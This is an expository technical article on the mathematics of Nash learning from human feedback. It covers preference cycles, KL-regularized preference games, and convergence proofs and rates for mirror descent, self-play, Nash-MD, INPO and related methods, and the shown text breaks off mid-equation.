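# Convergence theory for Nash learning from human feedback: mirror descent, extragradient, optimistic and iterative methods

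## The preference game and what convergence means

Developers of large language models usually finish a model's training with human feedback. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, which is easier than grading each response. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these choices to fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model toward high scores. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses no such score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a game between two language models, in which each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats. Convergence theory studies whether a training method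 reaches that policy, and how fast.

### Why one score per response can fail

In the usual reward model, which goes back to Bradley and Terry (1952), each response $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. Because scores are real numbers, if a majority prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and a majority prefers $y_2$ to $y_3$, then a majority must also prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$.

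Real populations need not obey this, even when every member is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who score three responses as follows, each preferring the higher number:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| $y_3$ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person ranks the responses consistently. Persons 1 and 3 prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, persons 2 and 3 prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and persons 1 and 2 prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$, so every response still loses to another by two votes to one.

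No other choice of scores avoids this problem. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also estimate that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. With $n$ responses and at least three labelers who rank at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in $n$. Random ranking is a strong assumption, and people judging answers to a factual question probably agree far more. The result therefore suggests that cycles may be a problem in large sets of responses, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in practice.

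### The game and its equilibrium

Fix one prompt. A policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the possible responses to it. The preference matrix $P$ has the entries

$$P(y,y') = \Pr(\text{a random person prefers } y \text{ to } y') - \tfrac12 .$$

The entries of the preference matrix $P$ lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and swapping the two responses flips the sign, so $P$ is skew-symmetric: $P^\top = -P$. Papers shift and scale these entries differently. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) does not subtract $1/2$ from the preference probabilities, so $P + P^\top$ is a matrix of ones. This adds the same constant to every response's payoff and does not change which policy is best. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses entries twice as large, which changes the numerical limits on step sizes.

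If one player answers with $\pi$ and the other with $\pi'$, the first wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \pi^\top P \pi'$. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and payoffs. Any policy wins half the time against itself, which means $\pi^\top P \pi = 0$.

An equilibrium policy maximizes its worst-case result, $\min_{\pi'} \pi^\top P \pi'$. Call the best achievable worst case $v$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places without altering the value, and skew-symmetry then turns the swapped expression into its own negative:

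$$v = \max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \pi^\top P\pi' = \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} \pi^\top P\pi' = -\max_{\pi'}\min_{\pi} \pi'^\top P\pi = -v .$$

Hence $v = 0$. The equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $\pi^{*\top} P \pi' \ge 0$ for every opponent $\pi'$, so it wins at least half the time against any of them. Dudík and colleagues named such a policy a von Neumann winner. One always exists, even when the preferences contain cycles, because the policy may randomize.

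If a single response beats every other one, the policy that always gives this response is the only equilibrium, even when the remaining responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that if there is no such response and there are no ties, every equilibrium must mix responses. In a cycle of three, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, which follows from solving $P\pi = 0$.

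The rule explains a contrast that Munos and colleagues draw between the two approaches. Suppose a population has three kinds of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first kind, 30.3% of the population, prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. The second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$ and the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each makes up 34.8%. A Bradley-Terry model scores $y_1$ slightly above the rest, so a policy that maximizes the score always answers $y_1$. If the first kind instead becomes slightly more common than the others, that policy switches entirely to $y_2$. The equilibrium puts about 35% on each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 30% on $y_3$, and it shifts smoothly as the population changes.

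### A three-response example

A game with three responses is enough to show how the training methods differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, $y_2$ always beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ always beats $y_1$.

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same matrix to illustrate its method. All three margins are equal, so the only equilibrium is the uniform policy $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Unanimous cycles are an extreme case, but the three people in the table above produce the same matrix with every entry divided by three, so the results for one game carry over to the other after rescaling.

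### The KL penalty and the regularized game

In practice, developers start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and want to stay near it, so they rarely want the equilibrium of the preference game alone. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for staying near the reference: a learned preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and the reference may already be known to be safe.

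The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi'(y)} .$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi')$ is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance, since exchanging $\pi$ and $\pi'$ can change its value, but it bounds the $\ell_1$ distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\|\pi-\pi'\|_1$, is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi')}$.

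In the regularized game each player pays $\beta$ times its own divergence from the reference, so the first player's net payoff is

$$V_\beta(\pi,\pi') = \pi^\top P\pi' - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

Removing the penalty recovers the original game. When the reference policy is uniform, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) analyzes this form.

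Suppose the opponent's policy $\pi'$ stays fixed. The best response maximizes $\pi^\top P\pi' - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{(P\pi')(y)}{\beta} + c ,$$

where $(P\pi')(y)$ is the margin by which response $y$ beats the opponent on average, and $c$ is the same for every response. The best response is thus the reference policy with extra weight on whatever beats the opponent, and a small $\beta$ makes the reweighting sharp.

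At equilibrium both players use the same policy, and it is the best response to itself:

$$\log\pi = \log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{P\pi}{\beta} + c .$$

This is a fixed-point equation. If $B(\pi)$ denotes the best response to $\pi$, the equilibrium is the only policy that satisfies $\pi = B(\pi)$. Because $\pi$ appears on both sides, there is generally no explicit formula for it, and an algorithm has to approach it step by step.

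A solution exists by an extension of the minimax theorem to payoffs that are concave for one player and convex for the other. Uniqueness takes only a few lines. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both solve the equation. Subtract one equation from the other and take the inner product with $\pi_1-\pi_2$. The constants vanish because the entries of $\pi_1-\pi_2$ sum to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1) = \tfrac1\beta(\pi_1-\pi_2)^\top P(\pi_1-\pi_2) = 0 .$$

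The right-hand side is zero because $P$ is skew-symmetric. Both divergences must then be zero, so the two policies coincide. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with the same cancellation, in the more general setting of variational inequalities. The original game can have infinitely many equilibria.

With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium of the three-response game is uniform for every $\beta$, since $P\pi$ is zero at the uniform policy and the equation reduces to $\log\pi=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty generally moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game, but it does not here, so the example isolates the speed of convergence.

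### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

An algorithm's output will never be exactly at equilibrium, so a theorem needs a measure of how far off it is. The duality gap adds up what the best opponents could gain against a policy in either role:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\pi'^\top P\pi - \min_{\pi''}\pi^\top P\pi'' = 2\max_y (P\pi)(y) .$$

The last step holds because the two roles contribute equally by skew-symmetry, which gives the factor 2, and because the payoff is linear in the opponent's policy, so no mixture of responses does better than the best single response. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium.

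In the three-response game, the policy $\pi=(1/2,1/4,1/4)$ gives $y_1$ too often. Here $P\pi = (0,-1/8,1/8)$. The best opponent always answers $y_3$ and wins 5/8 of the time, and the duality gap is $2\times 1/8 = 1/4$.

In the regularized game the definition is the same with $V_\beta$ in place of the bare payoff. Substituting the best response $B(\pi)$ gives a compact form:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\beta(\pi) = 2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,B(\pi)) .$$

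The gap therefore directly measures how badly a policy fails the fixed-point equation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses half this quantity, counting only one role. For the policy $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$, the regularized gap is about 0.080 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.105 at $\beta=0.1$, well below the gap of 0.25 in the original game. An opponent who always answered $y_3$ would gain 1/8 but incur a penalty of $\beta\log 3$, or 0.55 at $\beta=0.5$, so the penalized opponent leans only slightly toward $y_3$.

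### What a convergence rate refers to

To interpret a convergence rate such as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of updates, a reader needs to know four things: which game it concerns, how it measures error, whether it describes the last policy or an average, and whether it counts updates or comparisons. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) compares published algorithms in a table. It lists a rate of $1/T$ for Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, and on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ for SPPO, a self-play method. These figures don't show which method is better, because the first is for the KL divergence between the last policy and the equilibrium of the regularized game, while the second is for the duality gap in the original game for the average of all policies.

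The choice of error measure alone can change an exponent. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the original game. No response beats it, so $(P\pi)(y)$ is at most $(P(\pi-\pi^*))(y)$, which is at most half of $\|\pi-\pi^*\|_1$. With Pinsker's inequality this gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)} .$$

So a divergence that falls like $1/T$ guarantees only a duality gap that falls like $1/\sqrt T$. Linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor at every update, stays linear, but the exponent in the bound halves. For example, Zhou and colleagues list the divergence for *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) as falling like $(1+\eta\beta)^{-T}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, while *Magnetic Preference Optimization* itself gives a bound on the duality gap with the exponent $T/2$.

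The average policy can have a duality gap of zero even when the last policy has the largest possible gap, 1. In the three-response game, for example, a training run could cycle forever, always answering $y_1$ after one update, $y_2$ after the next, and $y_3$ after the third. Each of these policies loses every time to some opponent, so its gap is 1. Yet the average over any three consecutive policies is uniform and has a gap of zero, so the run would satisfy a convergence theorem that covers only the average.

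Averaging policies takes almost no computation when each policy is a small table of probabilities. With language models, the average policy is a mixture in which a randomly chosen past model answers each prompt, so all the past models have to be kept. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a run of 1,000 updates would leave 14 terabytes of models to store and serve. Computing the probability that the mixture gives to a single response would mean running every one of them. Averaging the parameters instead yields one model, but it only approximates the mixture because a neural network's output is not linear in its parameters. Munos and colleagues tried a version of parameter averaging called Nash-EMA. Because of these problems, most of the later theory focuses on last-iterate guarantees.

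Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish iteration complexity, the number of updates an algorithm needs, from sample complexity, the number of comparisons it needs. An algorithm that needs few updates can still need a great deal of data. Many theorems bound only the number of updates and assume that each update has access to the exact value of $P\pi$, the average margin of every response against the current policy. For a real population, $P\pi$ has to be estimated. A win rate near one half, estimated from $n$ comparisons, has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so estimating a single entry of $P\pi$ with a standard error of 0.01 takes roughly 2,500 comparisons, and the policy changes at the next update.

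### Spirals around the equilibrium

The fixed-point equation suggests an obvious algorithm, which is to repeatedly replace the current policy with its best response, $\pi_{t+1}=B(\pi_t)$. This update can fail to converge, and a short calculation in the three-response game shows when it works.

Let $\delta = \pi-\pi^*$ be the error. Its three entries sum to zero, so it lies in a plane. Near equilibrium, any smooth update acts on this plane approximately as a matrix. Because the cycle looks the same from each of its three responses, this matrix can only rotate and scale the plane, which is equivalent to multiplying by a complex number $\lambda$. The angle of $\lambda$ is the rotation per update, and its modulus $|\lambda|$ is the factor by which the error grows or shrinks. The policy spirals inward and converges linearly if $|\lambda|<1$, and spirals outward if $|\lambda|>1$.

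The preference matrix itself turns the plane by a quarter turn and scales it by $\sqrt3/2$, so its multiplier is $i\sqrt3/2$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit. The quarter turn reflects the cycle. Too much $y_1$ creates no direct pressure toward less $y_1$; it makes $y_3$ attractive and $y_2$ unattractive. Expanding the best response around the uniform policy gives $\delta_{t+1}\approx P\delta_t/(3\beta)$, and therefore

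$$\lambda = \frac{i\sqrt3}{6\beta}\approx\frac{0.289\,i}{\beta} .$$

The iteration converges for $\beta$ above 0.289. At $\beta=0.5$, two updates multiply the error by about $-1/3$. This is consistent with the exact updates, which take $(0.500,0.250,0.250)$ to $(0.326,0.254,0.419)$ and then to $(0.281,0.363,0.356)$. The probability of $y_1$ goes from 0.167 above its equilibrium value of $1/3$ to 0.053 below it.

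At $\beta=0.1$ the modulus is 2.89. From the same start, the policy puts 73% on $y_3$ after one update, 86% on $y_2$ after two and 95% on $y_1$ after three, each time moving to the response that beats the previous one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) has a similar general result, that the best-response update converges at a geometric rate when a certain norm of the game is below 1. Outside that range, the paper adds a second KL term that ties each new policy to the one before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics of alignment, also calls for conservative updates if the last policy is to converge. The size of the update matters in the three-response game because the push on the policy is at right angles to its error, so a long step in that direction leaves the policy farther from equilibrium than it began.

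## Mirror descent in self-play: from the average policy to the last policy

Mirror descent takes shorter steps than the best-response update. Each update still moves toward whatever beats the current policy, but it pays a penalty for leaving that policy behind. In the original game, with step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\left\{\eta\,\pi^\top P\pi_t-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right\}.$$

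The calculation that gave the best response also solves this problem:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_t)(y)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{y}\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(P\pi_t)(y)} .$$

The exponential factor is above 1 for responses that beat the current policy and below 1 for those that lose to it, and $Z_t$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Researchers in online learning call this update multiplicative weights, or Hedge. In the three-response game with $\eta=0.5$, one update changes the policy from $(0.500,0.250,0.250)$ to $(0.500,0.235,0.266)$. From the same starting policy, the best response at $\beta=0.1$ put 73% of the probability on $y_3$.

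### From regret to the duality gap

The guarantee for the average policy follows from one identity. Take the logarithm of the update and average it over any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)-\eta\,\pi^\top P\pi_t+\log Z_t .$$

If $\pi$ beats the current policy, the update moves toward $\pi$ in proportion to the winning margin, apart from a small correction $\log Z_t$. The margins $(P\pi_t)(y)$ lie in an interval of length 1, and their average under $\pi_t$ is $\pi_t^\top P\pi_t=0$. Jensen's inequality therefore gives $\log Z_t\ge 0$, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for random variables with limited range, gives $\log Z_t\le\eta^2/8$.

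Now sum the identity over $T$ updates. The divergences cancel in pairs except for the first and the last, and dropping the last leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^\top P\pi_t\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The largest value of the left-hand side over all $\pi$ is the regret $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, the amount by which the best fixed policy would have outscored the learner. The learner's own score doesn't appear because a policy earns exactly zero against itself. Since payoffs are linear, winning a total of $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ against the sequence $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ is the same as winning $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ against their average $\bar\pi_T$. The duality gap counts this twice, once for each role:

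$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_T)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}\le\frac{2D}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{4},$$

where $D=\max_\pi\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)$ is the logarithm of one over the smallest starting probability. A small step makes the first term large and a large step makes the second term large. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8D/T}$ balances them and gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_T)\le\sqrt{\frac{2D}{T}} .$$

Starting from $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$, where $D=\log 4$, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 28,000 updates with a step of 0.02. From a uniform start over $n$ responses, $D=\log n$, so the required number of updates grows only in proportion to $\log n$. That number is still large for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so $D$ is about 1,150 and the same guarantee takes 23 million updates.

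### One player instead of two

The classical way to solve a zero-sum game with Hedge is to run two learners against each other. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference games need only one. If two copies of the same learner start from the same policy, skew-symmetry gives them the same payoffs, so they make the same update, and by induction they never differ. Running only one copy halves the memory and avoids the instability of training two networks as adversaries.

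Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). It rewards each sampled response with its win rate against other samples from the same policy, then trains the policy on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The theorem behind SPO covers any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, not just Hedge, and bounds the average policy's error by $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. For tasks with $H$ successive decisions and $|A|$ actions at each, it gives a bound of $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$, with payoffs between $-1$ and $1$. They first assume that the learner sees the exact payoffs, then extend the argument to a learner that sees only individual comparisons.

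They also obtain a faster rate when one option beats every other by more than $\Delta$ and no margin among the others exceeds $\Delta$. The average policy's error then falls like $|\Pi|/(\Delta T)$ up to logarithms, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of options. The identity above shows why this case is easier. When $\pi$ is the winning option, the term $-\eta\,\pi^\top P\pi_t$ moves the policy toward that option at every update. For small steps this term outweighs $\log Z_t$, so the last policy converges too. The factor $|\Pi|$ limits the result to small sets of options, since for a language model $|\Pi|$ would be the number of possible responses.

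Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently developed a method with a similar name, SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. For a single prompt, the two methods have the same ideal update. SPPO trains a language model to approximate this update by regressing the log-ratio between the new and old policies on the win rate. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the duality gap of the average policy is of order $1/\sqrt T$. Their proof assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent each updated policy exactly. As with the earlier method, the proof gives no guarantee for the last policy.

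### Why the last policy spirals outward

The same identity rules out convergence of the last policy in many cyclic games. Suppose the equilibrium $\pi^*$ gives every response positive probability. No response beats $\pi^*$, and the average margin against it under $\pi^*$ itself is zero, so every response must tie with it. Hence $\pi^{*\top}P\pi_t=0$, and the identity reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+\log Z_t .$$

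Since $\log Z_t$ is never negative, no update brings the policy closer to equilibrium, whatever the step size. The divergence grows at every update unless all responses do equally well against the current policy.

In the three-response game, expanding the update around the uniform policy gives $\delta_{t+1}\approx\delta_t+\eta P\delta_t/3$, so the multiplier and its modulus are

$$\lambda=1+\frac{i\sqrt3}{6}\,\eta,\qquad|\lambda|=\sqrt{1+\frac{\eta^2}{12}} .$$

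At $\eta=0.5$ the modulus is about 1.010. The policy rotates by about 8 degrees per update and completes a cycle in 44 updates, while its error grows by 57%. The average of those 44 policies has only 9% of the initial error, because errors on opposite sides of the cycle nearly cancel.

Shorter steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. Running 28,000 updates with a step size of 0.02 guarantees a gap of 0.01 for the average policy, but the last policy's error still grows by roughly 60% over the run.

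An experiment with SPO shows the same pattern in a neural network. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with cyclic preferences about where it ends up. Each position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the outer edge wins. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's final position repeatedly traced full circles, so the policies covered all directions on average, although each policy headed in one direction. The theorem applies to the mixture of policies, but the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that performs best on validation data.

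### Nash-MD

The KL penalty supplies the inward pull that the original game lacks. The Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues applies it before each mirror-descent step, by mixing the current policy with the reference:

$$m_t(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}}{W_t},$$

where $W_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a geometric mixture, an average of log-probabilities. With $\eta\beta=0.05$, for example, the mixture takes 95% of each log-probability from the current policy and 5% from the reference. Nash-MD then takes an ordinary mirror-descent step that both starts from $m_t$ and plays against it:

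$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\left\{\eta\,\pi^\top Pm_t-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m_t)\right\},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto m_t(y)\,e^{\eta(Pm_t)(y)} .$$

The convergence proof follows these two moves. Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the equilibrium of the regularized game. For any policy $\pi$, the definition of the mixture gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|m_t)=(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)+\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log W_t .$$

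Setting $\pi=m_t$ makes the left-hand side zero, which shows that $\log W_t$ is at most $-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(m_t\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting $\pi=\pi^*_\beta$ instead then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|m_t)\le(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)+\eta\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(m_t\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

For the mirror-descent step, Munos and colleagues use a general lemma that yields

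$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|m_t)-\eta\,\pi^{*\top}_\beta Pm_t+2\eta^2 .$$

Substitute the previous bound into this one. The payoff and the two penalties combine into exactly the regularized payoff of the equilibrium against the mixture:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)-\eta\,V_\beta(\pi^*_\beta,m_t)+2\eta^2 .$$

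An equilibrium policy never has a negative payoff, so the middle term can go. What remains is the recursion

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_t)+2\eta^2 .$$

With a fixed step, the error bound shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor of $2\eta/\beta$. To remove the floor, Munos and colleagues let the step decay as $\eta_t=2/(\beta(t+2))$, counting from $t=0$. At the first update $\eta_0\beta=1$, so the mixture is the reference itself and $\pi_1$ is the best response to it. If the divergence after $t$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(t+1))$, the recursion bounds the next one by

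$$\left(1-\frac{2}{t+2}\right)\frac{8}{\beta^2(t+1)}+\frac{8}{\beta^2(t+2)^2}\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(t+2)} .$$

By induction,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)} .$$

This guarantee is for the last policy, and its constant does not depend on the number of responses or the smallest reference probability. However, the number of updates required grows quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates at $\beta=0.1$ and 8 million at $\beta=0.01$. The bound is also uninformative early in a run. The equilibrium has a non-negative payoff against the reference, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta=0.1$. The theorem does not guarantee a smaller divergence than this until about update 160.

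The number of updates is this high partly because the general lemma does not use the fact that $m_t$ ties with itself. Using that fact, Hoeffding's lemma replaces $2\eta^2$ with $\eta^2/8$. The same induction then gives $1/(2\beta^2(T+1))$, which keeps the $1/T$ rate but cuts the number of updates from 80,000 to 5,000.

### The same penalty with a different opponent

Plain mirror descent can also run directly on the regularized game. Munos and colleagues write it in a form that shows how little separates it from Nash-MD:

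$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\left\{\eta\,\pi^\top P\pi_t-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m_t)\right\}.$$

Both methods start their step from the mixture $m_t$. Nash-MD also plays against $m_t$, while plain mirror descent plays against the current policy $\pi_t$.

The change of opponent makes almost no difference to the path in the three-response game. With a uniform reference, the multipliers near equilibrium are

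$$\lambda_{\text{Nash-MD}}=(1-\eta\beta)\left(1+\frac{i\sqrt3}{6}\,\eta\right),\qquad\lambda_{\text{plain}}=1-\eta\beta+\frac{i\sqrt3}{6}\,\eta .$$

At $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ their moduli are 0.960 and 0.961. Both methods spiral inward and lose about 4% of the error per update.

With a fixed step, plain mirror descent and Nash-MD generally stop at different policies. A policy that plain mirror descent leaves unchanged satisfies the fixed-point equation of the regularized game exactly. When Nash-MD stops moving, its mixture $m$ satisfies that equation with a slightly larger penalty, $\beta/(1-\eta\beta)$, and its policy is the best response to $m$. At $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the effective penalty is 0.105. The larger penalty makes no difference in the three-response game, where the equilibrium is uniform for every penalty, but in general Nash-MD needs a decaying step to reach the intended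 equilibrium.

Proofs for plain mirror descent have a different difficulty, because the gradient of the penalty contains $\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which could become arbitrarily large. Nash-MD avoids this by absorbing the penalty into the mixture before it takes a step.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, deal with it by assumption. Their method, INPO, uses the plain mirror-descent update and fits each new policy by regression on sampled pairs of responses. They assume that $|\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))|$ never exceeds a constant $B$ for any response that the reference can produce. Write $C=\max(B\beta,1)$. With the same decaying step as Nash-MD, the last policy then satisfies

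$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T)\le\frac{32\,C^2}{\beta^2(T+1)} .$$

Zhang and colleagues also bound the duality gap of the average policy in the regularized game at order $C\sqrt{D/T}$, using a fixed step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Their proof again bounds the gap using regret, but it also uses the convexity of the KL divergence, which ensures that the average policy's penalty is no larger than the average of the individual policies' penalties.

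Zhou and colleagues object that the authors never verify the bounded-ratio assumption and that doing so is not straightforward. For exact updates, though, a short induction proves it. Let $R_t$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Each update multiplies every log-ratio by $1-\eta\beta$, adds $\eta(P\pi_t)(y)$, and shifts all of them by the same constant. The added terms lie in an interval of length $\eta$, so

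$$R_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\beta)R_t+\eta .$$

INPO starts at the reference policy, where $R=0$, and the recursion keeps $R_t$ below $1/\beta$ as long as $\eta\beta\le1$. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so the log-ratios cannot all be positive or all be negative. Zero therefore lies between the smallest and largest log-ratio, and no log-ratio exceeds $1/\beta$ in size. So the assumption holds with $B=1/\beta$, which makes $C=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, this bound allows a response's probability to change by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

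The objection still applies to neural networks. INPO fits each update on responses sampled from the current policy, so a large error on a response that the policy rarely produces can go undetected. The induction doesn't cover such errors, and they can accumulate from one update to the next.

Munos and colleagues also compare Nash-MD with MTPO, which Shani and colleagues proposed in 2024 for multi-turn conversations. MTPO uses the plain mirror-descent update too, and its last policy converges to the regularized equilibrium, but at a speed that depends on the inverse of the smallest nonzero reference probability. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half, the whole response has probability of about $10^{-30}$. A bound proportional to the inverse of such a probability would be useless for language models, although one that grew with the logarithm of that inverse might not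 be. The dependence can be avoided in the single-turn game because the bound $1/\beta$ on the log-ratios doesn't involve the smallest reference probability.

### Constant steps and their threshold

A rate of $1/T$ understates what the plain update can do. In the three-response game it converges linearly with a fixed step, provided the step is not too large. The modulus of its multiplier is

$$|\lambda|=\sqrt{(1-\eta\beta)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{12}} .$$

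At $\eta=0.5$ this is 0.961 for $\beta=0.1$ but 1.005 for $\beta=0.01$, so with the weaker penalty the policy spirals outward again. The penalty shrinks the error by a fraction $\eta\beta$ per update, which is proportional to the step. The sideways push from the game lengthens the error by about $\eta^2/24$, which is proportional to the square of the step. Halving the step therefore halves the inward pull but quarters the outward drift. The pull wins when

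$$\eta<\frac{24\beta}{1+12\beta^2},$$

which is about 2.1 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.24 for $\beta=0.01$.

The decaying schedule of Nash-MD and INPO starts well above this threshold when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.01$, the first step size is 100, and step sizes stay above 0.24 for roughly the first 830 updates. They then keep shrinking long after they are small enough, which slows convergence without any benefit in this game.

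Even with the best fixed step, convergence is slow when the penalty is weak. That step brings the modulus down to $1/\sqrt{1+12\beta^2}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 41 updates at $\beta=0.1$ and about 3,800, nearly 100 times as many, at $\beta=0.01$.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the linear rate beyond this example. Plain mirror descent replaces the penalty with its slope at the current policy. Magnetic mirror descent keeps the penalty whole:

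$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\left\{\eta\,\pi^\top P\pi_t-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)\right\}.$$

The reference acts as the magnet. Solving for the new policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\left[\pi_t(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta(P\pi_t)(y)}\right]^{1/(1+\eta\beta)},$$

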